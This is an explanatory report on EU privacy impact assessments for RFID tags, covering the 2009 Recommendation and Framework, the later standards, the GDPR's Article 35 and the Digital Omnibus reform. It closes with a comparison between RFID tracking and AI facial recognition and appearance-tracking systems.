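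To reduce the loyalty card risk, the chain programs its door readers to discard the number of any garment it has already sold, and keeps the two databases apart. If these controls work, the risk falls from high to low. But they don't prevent a stranger's reader from picking up the tag once the coat has left the shop, where only protection on the tag itself can help.

A shop that wanted to deactivate its tags might not have had the means to do so. In *Passwortschutz heißt der Königsweg* ("Password protection is the ideal solution"), an interview with the German trade magazine RFID im Blick, Spiekermann complained that GS1's standard did not provide for passing a tag's deactivation command along the supply chain to the till.

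The chain could spend less by relying on "natural" controls, which the drafters also accepted. These are circumstances that reduce a risk without any action by the operator, such as the absence of readers. The drafters reasoned that tracking is not a likely risk where no company expects to profit from installing readers that could track people.

This is reasonable, since nobody can read a tag without a reader. In a 2004 paper, which Spiekermann translated in a slide presentation, GS1 Germany argued that readers were expensive and that shops would install them only where they were useful, such as at tills, exits and shelves. Making every retailer guard against equipment that was still rare would have cost a lot and protected few people.

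But the chain does not control who buys readers, and its tags may work for decades. A new reader in the shopping centre would make the chain's assessment out of date without its knowledge. Major changes in technology are supposed to prompt a new assessment, but the chain could not then recall the coats it had sold. The argument also becomes weaker if many retailers use it, because each leaves its tags live on the grounds that there are few readers, and the growing number of live tags gives other businesses a reason to install them.

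By 2014, the European Committee for Standardization was discussing "the challenge of having millions of readers in the hands of individuals" in *Analysis of privacy impact assessment methodologies relevant to RFID*. Phones that can read contactless cards generally cannot read the tags used in most clothing, so cheap readers weakened this control more for cards than for clothing.

### Deciding whether to switch off the tags

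In step 4, the operator records its decision and any residual risk, meaning risk that remains after the controls are in place. It may approve the system if no significant residual risk remains. If it does not approve the system, it must draw up a plan to correct the problems and carry out a new assessment. A named person signs and dates the decision, and the operator's privacy or security officer should receive the report.

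The ratings determine whether the clothing chain deactivates the tag at the till. If the chain rates both risks low, it can conclude that live tags are not a likely threat and use the exception in the Recommendation. The coat then leaves the shop with a working tag, which the woman can have deactivated free of charge if she asks. If the chain accepts the consumer group's medium rating and adds no protection to the tag, it should deactivate the tag unless she agrees to keep it working. This second outcome involves some interpretation, because the drafters did not say whether a medium risk counts as a "likely threat". They wrote only that the key question was whether tracking was likely and became an "undismissable risk".

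The whole chain's policy can therefore depend on one judgement about strangers with readers.

Metro, which also left its tags active, had received only one request to deactivate them and took this as a sign of low demand. EDRi pointed out that industry representatives had themselves often claimed that shops could not adequately explain RFID risks at the till.

### The German guideline

In November 2011, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a guideline that makes the ratings more systematic. According to BSI's *Privacy Impact Assessments (PIAs)*, the office developed it with the Vienna University of Economics and Business to help German companies follow the Recommendation efficiently. Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel, who describe the guideline's method, considered the Framework the only guide to privacy assessments with a valid process, but "methodologically weak"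 compared with the methods that security specialists used.

Their method has seven steps. The operator describes the system, sets privacy targets, decides how much protection each target needs, identifies threats, chooses controls, records the residual risks and writes a report. The main change is that the operator judges harm separately from likelihood, before looking at any particular threat.

The operator considers how missing a target would damage its own finances and reputation, and the finances, reputation and freedom of the people affected. It rates each kind of damage as limited, considerable or devastating, and the worst rating determines whether the target needs low, medium or high protection.

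For the security target, the clothing chain would ask what would happen if strangers could read the tags in its customers' coats. It might expect limited damage to its finances but considerable damage to its reputation, given the boycott that Benetton had faced. It might also expect limited damage to the woman's finances and reputation but considerable damage to her freedom if somebody used the tag to follow her. The worst rating is "considerable", so the target needs medium protection. The chain cannot offset the harm to her freedom against the limited financial losses.

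The operator then marks each threat as likely or unlikely. Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel rejected a finer scale because they believed a threat to a human right must be dealt with whatever its exact probability. The experts in their workshops also could not put numbers on most threats. Every likely threat needs a control, and the control's strength depends on how much protection the target needs. A numbering system links targets, threats and controls, so a reader can see if a threat has no control. The researchers supplied a list of 60 threats and 27 controls for RFID systems.

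This is a clear improvement in how operators rate harm, but likelihood now matters even more. If the chain rates strangers as "unlikely" to read the tags, it needs no control to prevent this, however serious the harm would be. The chain and the consumer group could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the tags even if they disagreed only about that likelihood.

Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel applied the method to an imaginary retailer with tagged products, loyalty cards, smart shelves and self-service checkouts. They concluded that the retailer should kill or deactivate every product tag at the checkout unless the customer explicitly asked to keep it for extra services. Metro had reached the opposite conclusion about its own shops. The two systems may have differed, but the contrast suggests that who carries out the assessment can matter as much as the method.

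Most of the workshops lasted six to eight hours, and all the participants admitted that they had been unaware of most of the legal requirements discussed. Risk managers thought mainly about damage to the company's image, and technical staff about technical faults. Both groups had to work hard to see the system from the customer's side, although they improved with practice. The six experts who took part are too few to represent industry, but they included people whose jobs would involve such assessments.

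The researchers acknowledged that they had tested the method "only in a theoretical context" and had no way to measure how well an operator carried out each step. There was at least some practical experience by the guideline's launch in Berlin, where the programme included a talk by the chief information officer of the fashion company Gerry Weber on using the guideline in the textile industry.

### Who checks the operator's answers?

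Under the Framework, the clothing chain sets its own criteria for whether a system is ready, rates its own risks and approves the result. It has a financial interest in a low rating, and nobody outside the company has to agree before the system launches.

This arrangement is practical because the chain knows its system better than an outsider does and can change the design while changes are still cheap. Authorities also had few staff. EDRi's *New Guidelines to RFID Privacy Impact Assessments* (2011) reports that Germany's data protection commissioner, Peter Schaar, said at the Berlin launch that authorities might not be able to check every report, but that the assessments and what companies did about them would become important in inspections. A signed report would give an inspector something to compare with the actual system and a person to hold responsible, but an inspection would come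 too late for customers who had already taken home live tags.

Consulting customers could expose a self-serving rating earlier. The drafters told operators to consult groups representing the people affected, but only "as far as is appropriate". If the clothing chain had asked, it would probably have met opposition. Günther and Spiekermann (2005) found that 73% of a representative sample of 129 German shoppers wanted tags permanently deactivated at the checkout, even if that meant losing benefits such as warranty claims without a receipt. The sample was small, and people's answers in a study can differ from their behaviour in a shop. The study is still better evidence of what customers wanted than the single request at Metro, because the researchers had explained the choice to participants.

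The operator can also remove confidential business information and security details from the report before an authority sees it, as long as they are "not specifically pertinent to privacy and data protection implications". A report that described a weak password system could help an attacker, but an authority often needs the same details. For example, the range of the chain's door readers and the way it protects its tag passwords are security details that also affect whether someone could track the woman in the coat. The chain decides which details are relevant to privacy, and an authority that receives the shortened report may not know what is missing.

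Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel recommended two versions instead: a detailed one for the company and the authority's audits, and a clear summary for customers and the media. This would keep security details from the public while letting the authority see them.

### Systems already in use

The Framework was to take effect by August 2011. Operators did not have to assess systems that were already running unless a change called for a new or revised assessment. Such changes included using the data for a new purpose, processing new types of information, weakening the controls, and moving to a different level in the decision tree. An unexpected data breach or serious complaints from outside the company could also require a new or revised assessment.

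If the clothing chain had introduced its tags in 2010, it could have kept using them without an assessment. It would have lost that exemption by connecting its door readers to the loyalty scheme, but probably not by opening ten more shops with the same equipment, even though thousands more people would then carry its tags.

The best argument for exempting existing systems is that an assessment before launch can change a design, while an operator may have to replace expensive equipment to fix a system that is already running. ENISA had warned in 2010 that the same approach could not work for both new and existing systems. But that was a reason to create a different assessment for existing systems, perhaps with more time to make changes, rather than to exempt them.

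The exemption mattered most for travel cards and building passes, which can reveal more about a person than a tagged coat can and were often in use well before 2011. Their operators could keep using them without an assessment, while a shop that introduced tagged coats in 2012 was supposed to complete one first.

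## Did operators carry out the assessments, and what changed for the public?

Very few operators probably carried out the assessments. No authority appears to have published a count, and the best evidence is a lawyer's summary of an official review that found almost no implementation. The European standards meant to make the assessment routine were not published until 2014, five years after the Recommendation. In 2015, the British book trade's advisory body told libraries not to panic and to wait for a law.

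### The Commission's review

Some lawyers initially expected more. The law firm Hunton acknowledged in *EU Commission issues recommendation on RFID privacy and data protection* that the Recommendation was not binding but warned that its influence "should not be underestimated". A plain-language summary on the website of Lexing, a network of law firms, told readers to expect action within months on both existing and new systems. It added that the Commission would report in two to three years and propose further measures if necessary.

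The report was due in May 2012, or in February 2014 under the Working Party's suggested timetable. In July 2014 the Commission issued a press release about the new standards, reproduced in WiredGov's *EU-wide logo and “data protection impact assessments” aim to boost the use* (2014). The release listed the Commission's work on RFID since 2006 but did not include the number of operators that had carried out assessments.

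The EU did eventually review the Recommendation, according to *Happy EU Data Protection Day!*, a short commentary for financial firms by Sam Tyfield, a lawyer at Vedder Price. Tyfield wrote that the EU had "just issued" the review and had found take-up by member states "to be very low". He also put implementation at "nil/close to nil" and said that the EU would consider giving the Recommendation "more teeth in 2016". The commentary is undated, but Data Protection Day falls on 28 January, so he probably wrote it in January 2015 or January 2016.

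This evidence is limited and second-hand. Tyfield did not say who answered the reviewers' questions, how many countries replied or what counted as implementation. His tone was jokey, and he used "RFID" loosely, including swipe cards, which usually have a magnetic strip and no radio. But he had no obvious reason to invent the finding, since he was trying to persuade firms to take the subject seriously.

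His summary also concerns governments more than operators. A member state could implement the Recommendation by publicising it, making the assessment compulsory or arranging for an authority to receive the reports, but a company could carry out an assessment in a country that had done none of these things. Even for governments, "nil" is not quite right, because Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had published its guideline in 2011, and "close to nil" fits the other evidence better.

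### Traces of actual assessments

Metro is the clearest case of a company that said it had carried out an assessment. It found no likely threat and left its tags on. Metro did not say that the assessment had changed its decision, so in the best-known example, the assessment justified what the company was already doing.

Metro also helped to produce a tool for other companies. In December 2011, GS1, which had led the drafting of the Framework, released RFID assessment software after seven months of work with Metro, Carrefour, Wal-Mart and Procter & Gamble, as IAPP (2011) reported. The software was a free Excel workbook, according to RFID Journal's *GS1 Releases Privacy-Assessment Tool for RFID Users*. Companies answered a series of questions to identify their privacy risks and what they might need to improve. GS1 aimed the tool mainly at retailers.

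The workbook shows that four very large companies spent time on the method, but not that any of them filed a report with an authority or that anyone who downloaded the workbook filled it in. A company could complete it without leaving a public record.

For other sectors, there is analysis but hardly any record of operators carrying out assessments. In June 2014, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published a technical report on libraries, shops, transport and banking, *Information technology – RFID privacy impact assessment analysis for specific sectors*. The report draws on industry workshops and seminars in several member states and examines how travel cards, library books and contactless bank cards would fare under the Framework. It was meant to help CEN write its standard, unlike an assessment that a transport company carries out on its own cards before launch.

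The data protection authorities did not publish the figures that EDRi wanted, so there is no number to compare with Tyfield's phrase. The Recommendation did not call for a public register, and the authorities had no duty to create one.

### The standards of 2014

The Commission asked Europe's three standards bodies for RFID privacy standards in December 2008, before it issued the Recommendation. The bodies accepted early in 2009, took until May 2011 to work out which standards they needed, and spent three more years writing them. The eleven resulting documents cover the assessment, the public sign, the threats to tags, the use of mobile phones as readers and several related subjects.

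Under EN 16570, operators should display a common RFID sign wherever they use readers, label the devices that read or write tags, and tell the public where to find out more. Book Industry Communication, the British book trade's supply chain organisation, noted in a 2015 advisory on both standards that the sign was also supposed to go on every tagged item, which could mean a sticker on every book in a library.

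EN 16571, *Information technology – RFID privacy impact assessment process*, turns the Framework into a detailed, 103-page procedure. CEN approved it on 14 May 2014. The Framework had required a full assessment at levels 2 and 3. CEN kept the full assessment for level 3 but limited level 2 to the "controlled domain of the application", apparently the part of the system that the operator runs. If so, a level 2 operator could again concentrate on its own premises and pay less attention to what happens to tags in the street, which was one of the regulators' complaints in 2010.

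In other respects the standard is stricter than the Framework, which did not define "low", "medium" and "high". Book Industry Communication (2015) explained the new method to librarians in a separate advisory. The operator looks up values in tables for the things at risk, the types of data on the tag and the threats, adjusts them for how likely each threat is over time, and adds them up. The operator then subtracts points for countermeasures such as encryption or a password, and compares the result, called the residual risk, with the currently acceptable threshold.

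Including time improves the assessment of an item like the winter coat, which its owner may wear for years. The scoring also makes two operators' results easier to compare. But the numbers can look more certain than they are, because operators can take a figure from a table of standard values without knowing any better how likely a stranger is to read a tag. Book Industry Communication made a related point from the librarian's perspective, that the sum was easy but valuing every asset and threat was complicated.

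CEN reduced the work for smaller organisations, which had to examine fewer types of data and fewer threats:

| Size of organisation | Employees | Turnover | Data types to assess | Threats to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Under 250 | Under €50 million | 6 | 4 |
| Small | Under 50 | Under €10 million | 4 | 3 |
| Micro | Under 10 | Under €2 million | 2 | 2 |

This is a sensible way to limit costs, but the size of a shop doesn't affect how easily its tags can be read. A boutique with nine employees could sell the same coat as the chain with 60 shops and examine only two threats.

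The operator was also supposed to write a short summary, available to the public on request, that included the system's risk score and the countermeasures. This would have been more useful to the woman with the coat than the information policy in the Recommendation, because she could have compared one shop's score with another's, provided the shops had calculated them.

CEN planned a Registration Authority that would collect descriptions of tags and readers from manufacturers, so that operators would not have to research their own equipment. In April 2015, ten months after the standard came out, Book Industry Communication still did not know who the authority would be or who would pay for it. Someone would also have to persuade manufacturers to contribute.

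When the Commission announced the standards, it described the Recommendation as stronger than it was. Its press release said that companies should conduct assessments "reviewed by national data protection authorities", but the Recommendation called only for operators to make them available. The Commission also said that shops should deactivate tags by default, immediately and free of charge, and left out the exception that Metro had relied on. It said that people with travel passes or tagged clothes "will know that smart chips are present thanks to the RFID sign". The standards, like the Recommendation, were voluntary, so this would be true only where an operator chose to put up the sign.

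### What British libraries were told

Libraries are a good test of the Recommendation because their tags have to keep working after a book is borrowed, so that a self-service machine can read them when the book is returned. Most library tags hold no personal data, but the number on the tag links to a record in the library's database, and a book's title can reveal a good deal about the person carrying it. Book Industry Communication therefore considered libraries "quite a high risk" and thought they would need the full assessment.

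Its advice was nonetheless "not to panic", because the standard was not yet UK law and might become law only in part. Trade bodies might also produce templates that would reduce the work considerably, and libraries with the same equipment could share their results. It was blunter in the joint advisory, where it called the assessment "potentially very onerous" and told libraries not to be rushed into buying consultancy or software before the law made the requirements clear. It also planned to lobby for an implementation that would protect privacy "at sensible cost". It did recommend putting up the basic signs, as good practice.

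A library would understandably follow this advice, since many had little money and nobody could penalise them for waiting. But the Recommendation had called for operators to carry out assessments since 2009, and the Framework had been ready since 2011. In 2015, advisers to libraries, a sector with many tags and high risks, were still treating the assessment as something that might be required one day.

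Tyfield's advice to financial firms was more encouraging but had a similar effect. He said any firm with access cards was an RFID operator and advised firms to "play nicely" before the EU took a firmer line. He thought this would mean a notice on the bulletin board and "another lugubrious HR process", which might have disappointed employees whose passes recorded every door they opened.

### Why so few?

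The library advice is the best direct evidence on this question. One sector's advisers told operators to put off the assessment, mainly because no law required it and also because of the expected cost. This is evidence about Britain in 2015, but extending it to German shops or French bus companies is a reasonable inference, since the Recommendation had no more legal force there.

The lack of a sanction probably mattered as much to governments as to operators. The Commission could not take a country to court for ignoring a recommendation. From January 2012 governments were also negotiating a new data protection law that would make some assessments compulsory, and the 2014 press release mentioned the coming requirement. A ministry with limited staff had little reason to write separate rules for radio tags in the meantime, though no government is on record as giving this reason for not acting.

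The late standards are a weaker excuse. They could explain why a library that wanted ready-made values and templates waited, but not why large retailers did nothing. Retailers had an approved method from February 2011 and GS1's free workbook from that December, and the German guideline was also available. If the lack of a method had been the main obstacle, operators should have carried out a noticeable number of assessments in the two and a half years before the standards appeared.

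Cost is harder to judge. The Commission's officials had guessed that assessing a simple system could cost as little as €50. In 2015 Book Industry Communication gave no figure but thought that libraries might need central funding if they had to apply both standards in full. Both views may be fair, because filling in a workbook for a low-risk stockroom takes far less effort than working through 103 pages for a library network. Neither is evidence that any operator abandoned an assessment because of the expense.

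Perhaps there was less to assess than people had expected. In 2009 officials were preparing for tags on supermarket goods, but most groceries still carry barcodes. That would explain a small number of assessments by supermarkets, but not by other sectors. RFID Journal reported in 2011 that postal services, transport agencies and libraries across the EU were already using the technology, and in 2014 the Commission described its use in healthcare and banking as "exploding". Many of the older systems were exempt under the Framework until their operators changed them, but new systems were not exempt.

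Unlike the other explanations, the absence of a register may have hidden assessments as well as discouraged them. Operators were unlikely to be noticed if they skipped an assessment, and they got no public credit for completing one. The true number could therefore be higher than the surviving evidence suggests. But it would have to be much higher to change the general picture, given that the Commission had good reason to publicise a success and announced none.

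### What the effort did produce

The Framework itself was an achievement because companies and regulators who disagreed about what counted as personal data still agreed on a way to look for privacy risks. According to the abstract of *The RFID PIA developed by industry agreed by regulators*, it was the first privacy impact assessment that the European Commission had endorsed. In a 2016 staff paper on the internet of things, the Commission cited it as an example for further assessment methods, alongside one for smart electricity meters. The Irish standards store still listed EN 16571 as current in 2026.

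These benefits go to people who design assessments. Someone carrying a tag would have noticed only the signs, the published policies and deactivation at the till. There seems to be no survey of how many shops, libraries or stations put up the sign or published a policy. Metro's documented practice was to leave tags active at the till. Book Industry Communication thought that shops posed less risk than libraries because they could switch off their tags at the till, but that doesn't show that they did so.

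### Tags in shops today

Item tagging did take hold in clothing, as forecast. Chains such as Zara, Decathlon and Uniqlo tag individual garments, mainly to help staff count stock quickly and find missing sizes. Decathlon and Uniqlo also use the tags at self-service checkouts, where a customer drops everything into a tray and a reader lists all the items at once.

Some customers leave without a working tag for reasons unrelated to any assessment. When Zara introduced RFID across its shops in the 2010s, it put the chips in the hard plastic security tags that staff remove at the till, so that it could reuse the chips. Removing the tags protected customers at least as well as deactivating them would have. When the chip is in a paper price label, most people cut the label off and throw it away. A chip sewn into the garment stays with the wearer unless the shop disables it.

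Businesses in Europe do not seem to have made a practice of tracking returning shoppers in the way the Working Party described in 2005, as no case has been widely reported. The lack of reports is limited evidence, because people whose tags are read in secret would not notice. But a practice common enough to be profitable would have needed suppliers, salespeople and installers, and some of them would probably have talked about it.

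The assessments can hardly have caused this if very few operators carried one out. There are simpler explanations. Retail tags can be read only from a few metres away, and a reader at the door is useful for tracking only if many passers-by are wearing live tags. A shop that wants to recognise returning customers can learn more from a loyalty card, a phone app or a camera, all of which work without tags.

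Better evidence would be a case in which an operator changed its plans because of an assessment's findings, such as a shop switching off tags it had meant to leave on, or a bus company keeping journey records for less time. No such case is on record for RFID. Metro's prediction that strangers were unlikely to track its customers has held up reasonably well so far, but the company would have been just as right without the assessment.

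## What became of the RFID assessment in later EU law?

Since 2018, EU law has required an assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. The RFID Framework probably helped to bring this about, though the resemblance between the two is stronger evidence of this than the documents are. The newer law is binding and carries fines, but it does not require operators to send every assessment to an authority before launch or to publish a summary, both of which the Commission had asked RFID operators to do.

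### A second attempt, with smart meters

The European Commission first reused the RFID approach for smart meters, which record a household's electricity use at short intervals and transmit the readings. These can show when people get up, go out or are away on holiday. On 9 March 2012, less than a year after the signing of the RFID Framework, the Commission recommended that operators use a template developed at EU level to assess the meters' effect on data protection before installing them.

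An expert group of mostly industry representatives drafted the smart-meter template, and companies could choose whether to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2012), called this a "soft law" approach that drew on experience. The RFID Framework is the obvious source of that experience, since it was the first privacy assessment method the Commission had endorsed. The Framework therefore very likely influenced the template, although this inference rests partly on timing and design.

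In 2010 the Article 29 Working Party rejected the first RFID draft because it did not oblige operators to identify risks. The smart-meter drafters do not seem to have learned much from this. *Opinion 04/2013 on the Data Protection Impact Assessment Template*, which the Working Party adopted on 22 April 2013, found much the same fault with their draft. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the regulators objected that it did "not directly address the actual impacts on the data subjects", such as financial loss from a wrong bill, price discrimination, or crimes made easier by unauthorised profiling. They concluded that the template could not achieve its objective.

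The drafters revised the template, and the regulators issued a second opinion on 4 December 2013. Mondaq's *Article 29 Working Party remains critical of smart grids* reports that the regulators found a significant improvement but still wanted clarification. The European Commission recommended the template to member states in its *Commission Recommendation of 10 October 2014* (2014). A second version, the Smart Grid Task Force's *Data Protection Impact Assessment Template for Smart Grid and Smart Metering systems* (2018), came out four months after the GDPR began to apply.

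In both cases, a group dominated by industry paid too little attention to harm when it wrote the method, and the method improved only after regulators refused to endorse it. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a regulator's power to reject a method is worth having even when the method is voluntary.

### When the GDPR requires an assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It obliges the "controller", whoever decides the purposes and means of the processing, to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting anything likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article names three cases in which this is always necessary:

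- evaluating people systematically and extensively by automated means, where the results lead to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- processing sensitive data, such as health or biometric data that identifies people, or data about criminal convictions, on a large scale
- monitoring a publicly accessible area systematically and on a large scale

Each national data protection authority must also publish a list of other types of processing that need a DPIA.

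The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), usually known as WP 248, explain how to apply these tests. They list nine warning signs, including sensitive data, vulnerable people, new technology and the combining of datasets, and say that a system with two of them will usually need a DPIA. They define "publicly accessible area" broadly, as any place open to any member of the public, such as a street, a shopping centre, a station or a library. They give a camera system that picks out cars on a motorway and reads their number plates as an example of one that would need a DPIA.

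The clothing chain with 60 shops would probably need one too if its door readers logged the tags of everyone who came in. If the readers only checked for unpaid stock and kept no other numbers, it would be less clear whether it needed one, and the chain would have to decide for itself whether the risk was high.

A DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures planned to deal with those risks. The RFID Framework covered most of this, but it had no separate step requiring the operator to ask whether it needed the system. A retail chain that completed the Framework could show that its door readers were secure without explaining why an ordinary anti-theft gate would not be enough.

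A controller that fails to carry out a required DPIA can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Member states decide whether, and to what extent, their public bodies can be fined.

### How much of this came from RFID?

The GDPR mentions RFID tags once, in recital 30, which lists them among the identifiers that can leave traces that help to profile and identify people. This supports the position the regulators had taken since 2005 on the man with the tagged watch. The recital does not show where Article 35 came from, and the GDPR does not refer to the Framework.

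The timing makes it plausible that the Framework had some influence on the GDPR, but Article 35 might well look the same without it. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, nine months after one of its members had signed the Framework, so its officials had a recent example to draw on. They also had older ones. The 1995 Data Protection Directive already provided for "prior checking", in which an authority examined especially risky processing before it began, and the British data protection authority had published a handbook on privacy impact assessments in 2007.

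WP 248 contains the strongest evidence of a connection. Its first annex gives examples of existing assessment methods. Lewik's *Príloha č. 1 Príklady existujúcich DPIA rámcov*, a Slovak copy of that annex, lists the RFID Framework and the smart-meter template as EU frameworks for specific sectors. The regulators also encouraged other sectors to develop their own frameworks, according to PANELFIT's *Is there a standardized method for carrying out a DPIA*, a page from an EU research project's guidelines. So in 2017 the regulators still regarded the RFID Framework as a useful model for carrying out the new duty. This is evidence of influence on practice under Article 35, not on the article itself, which the legislature had adopted the year before.

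### Consulting the authority first

If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The EDPS takes the usual view that this duty applies when the risk is still high "even after mitigation measures have been identified". A literal reading of the article is broader and might cover any system that would be dangerous without safeguards.

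The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and it can take six more if the case is complex. Time spent waiting for information does not count. The authority can also use its ordinary powers, which include banning the processing. This procedure is a large advance on the six-week period in the RFID Recommendation. Silence does not count as approval, since the authority can still intervene later.

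But this procedure starts only if the controller itself rates the remaining risk as high. If the clothing chain rates the risk as medium, it can switch on its readers at once, and the authority will not hear about them. If it rates the risk as high, it must wait up to 14 weeks, or longer if the authority asks questions, and it may have to abandon the plan. A chain that wants to open on time therefore has a reason to choose "medium". The Framework had the same weakness, but it at least expected the authority to receive the report whatever the rating.

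There seems to be no published EU-wide count of how often controllers consult an authority beforehand, and the GDPR does not oblige authorities to include one in their annual reports. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that controllers were reducing their risks or that they were underrating them. Someone would have to read a sample of the DPIAs that were never sent to an authority to find out which.

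Article 36 lets member states go further and require prior authorisation for processing in the public interest, which would make the assessment part of a permit system.

### The separate rules for police

The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, applies when police process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 6 May 2018.

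Article 27 of the directive requires a DPIA for high-risk processing, but its rules are less detailed than the GDPR's. It does not list cases that always count as high risk, such as large-scale monitoring of public areas. It does not require the assessment to cover necessity and proportionality, although police have to meet those standards under other articles. Police must take into account the rights and legitimate interests of the people affected, but the article does not require them to seek those people's views.

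The directive is, however, stricter than the GDPR on prior consultation. Under Article 28, police must consult the authority if the DPIA shows that high risk would remain, or if the type of processing involves a high risk in itself, particularly because it uses new technology. A force therefore cannot avoid consultation just by rating its own safeguards highly. The authority can also list operations that always require consultation. It has six weeks to give advice and can take another month.

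The duty covers only processing that will form part of a new filing system, meaning a new structured set of personal data. A force that adds facial recognition software to its existing database of custody photographs might argue that it has not created one. The directive also leaves penalties to national law, so it has no equivalent of the €10 million fine.

### What was gained and what was lost

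| | RFID Recommendation and Framework | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Not binding | Binding in every member state |
| Trigger | A new RFID system, unless people do not carry its tags and it involves no personal data | Processing of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk |
| Delivery to an authority | At least six weeks before launch | Only if high risk remains or the authority asks |
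| Publication | A summary, in the operator's information policy | Not required |
| Consultation of those affected | As far as is appropriate | Where appropriate |
| Sanction | None | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |

Few operators seem to have followed the voluntary rules, so the most important change is that the GDPR legally requires controllers to assess high-risk systems. The GDPR also covers every technology, so a camera that tracks people by their gait doesn't need a separate recommendation.

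The loss of routine delivery was partly deliberate. The 1995 directive had required most controllers to notify the authority of their processing, which, according to recital 89 of the GDPR, took time and money without always improving protection. The legislature abolished this general duty so that authorities could concentrate on high risks. That is reasonable, but an authority can use a report even if it has no time to read it. From the delivery alone, it would learn that a system existed, who ran it and when it would start, and could then choose which systems to inspect. Under the GDPR, an authority can order a controller to hand over a DPIA at any time, but it first has to know that the system exists.

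In its April 2017 draft of WP 248, the Article 29 Working Party said that a DPIA should be published, "either in full or in part". In the final version of October 2017, it said that publication was not obligatory, though a summary could foster trust. A shopper therefore still has a right to know why a shop processes her data and how long it keeps them, but no general right to see the risks the shop identified.

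A less noticed loss is the coverage of systems whose operators say they handle no personal data. The RFID Recommendation applied to these systems, but the GDPR applies only where there is personal data. Recital 30 of the GDPR makes it harder for a shop to argue that the number on a coat's RFID tag is not personal data, but a shop that succeeds does not need to carry out a DPIA.

### The reform under negotiation

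The Commission proposed changes to these rules on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package on data law. At present the authority in each country lists the types of processing that need a DPIA, so a tracking system can be on one country's list but not another's. The Commission wants a single EU list of processing that needs a DPIA, another of processing that does not, and a common template and method. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, would draft all of these, and the Commission could revise them before adopting them.

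The EDPB and the EDPS welcomed the harmonisation but wanted the EDPB to make the final decision, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. National governments moved towards this position in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June 2026. Under the draft, the EDPB would establish and publish the lists, template and method itself within nine months of the new rules taking effect, and review them at least every three years. The Commission could then make the template official. National lists would stay valid until the EDPB's were ready.

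The Board published a draft template on 14 April 2026 without waiting for the law, and took comments until 9 June, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026). The EDPB's accompanying explainer (2026) includes a section for the views of the people affected or their representatives. If a controller leaves it blank, anyone who later reads the document will at least see the omission. The template is optional for now.

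The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have reopened the old argument about RFID. Under its proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that could not identify the person, even if a later recipient could. A shop could then have let customers leave with live tags and argued that the tag numbers were not personal data when it held them, whatever the next shop might do with them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Rijo (2026) nonetheless describes the result as a "relative" definition in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, presumably because under the new rules the same data could be personal for one holder and not for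 another.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. The proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments there. According to Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, the commissioner responsible, Michael McGrath, hopes Parliament will have a position in the first quarter of 2027, while an adviser to one member of the Parliament expects the work to run past February.

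The June draft's changes to Article 35 would make DPIAs more uniform but would not restore routine delivery of assessments or a published summary. The draft also does not amend the Law Enforcement Directive, so the new lists and template would not bind police forces that use facial recognition to look for suspects.

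## How far do AI identification systems resemble RFID tags?

AI identification systems threaten privacy in much the same way as RFID tags, but people have fewer ways to protect themselves. Both technologies can recognise people without their noticing and follow them without the operator learning their names. However, people cannot switch off their faces as they can a tag, the cameras are often already in place, and the software sometimes misidentifies people. An assessment of facial recognition therefore needs measurements that an RFID assessment could omit. Much of the recent evidence comes from Britain, which has left the EU but whose police have published detailed test results.

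### Recognition without notice or a name

People feel nothing when an RFID reader picks up the number of a tag in their coat or when a facial recognition camera scans their face. British police put up signs near live facial recognition, much as RFID operators were supposed to do near readers. But the equipment is becoming harder to spot. London's Metropolitan Police usually works from marked vans, but in a six-month pilot in Croydon it fixed cameras to lampposts and switched them on remotely. The cameras scanned almost half a million faces, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

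The closest equivalent to the tagged coat is software that follows people by their appearance. Track, made by the American company Veritone, searches video for a person by hair, body size, clothing and accessories, so it can find a coat that has no tag. Police forces and universities across the United States use it, and it helps police get around bans on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes*.

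Veritone advertises that Track can identify people "uniquely" without personally identifiable information, and that its clients therefore stay within privacy laws. GS1 said something similar about product tags, and the Working Party replied that recognising a returning customer already involves personal data. That reply applies at least as well to Track, because Track's purpose is to follow people, whereas a retailer could say it tagged coats to count them.

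### Reused pictures and borrowed figures

The RFID Framework gives the example of a company that reads every tag a person carries, including other companies' tags, to decide which advertisement to show. Facial recognition allows the same kind of reuse with photographs. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) explains that police can compare images from doorbells, dashcams and social media with their arrest photographs. The British government plans to let them search passport and immigration records too, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. People supplied the photographs in those records so that they could travel or live in the country.

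Operators of both technologies also depend on suppliers for technical facts, but operators of facial recognition depend on them more. A shop could check a tag's range with a reader and a tape measure, but it would need a large test to find a facial recognition error that affects one passer-by in 50,000.

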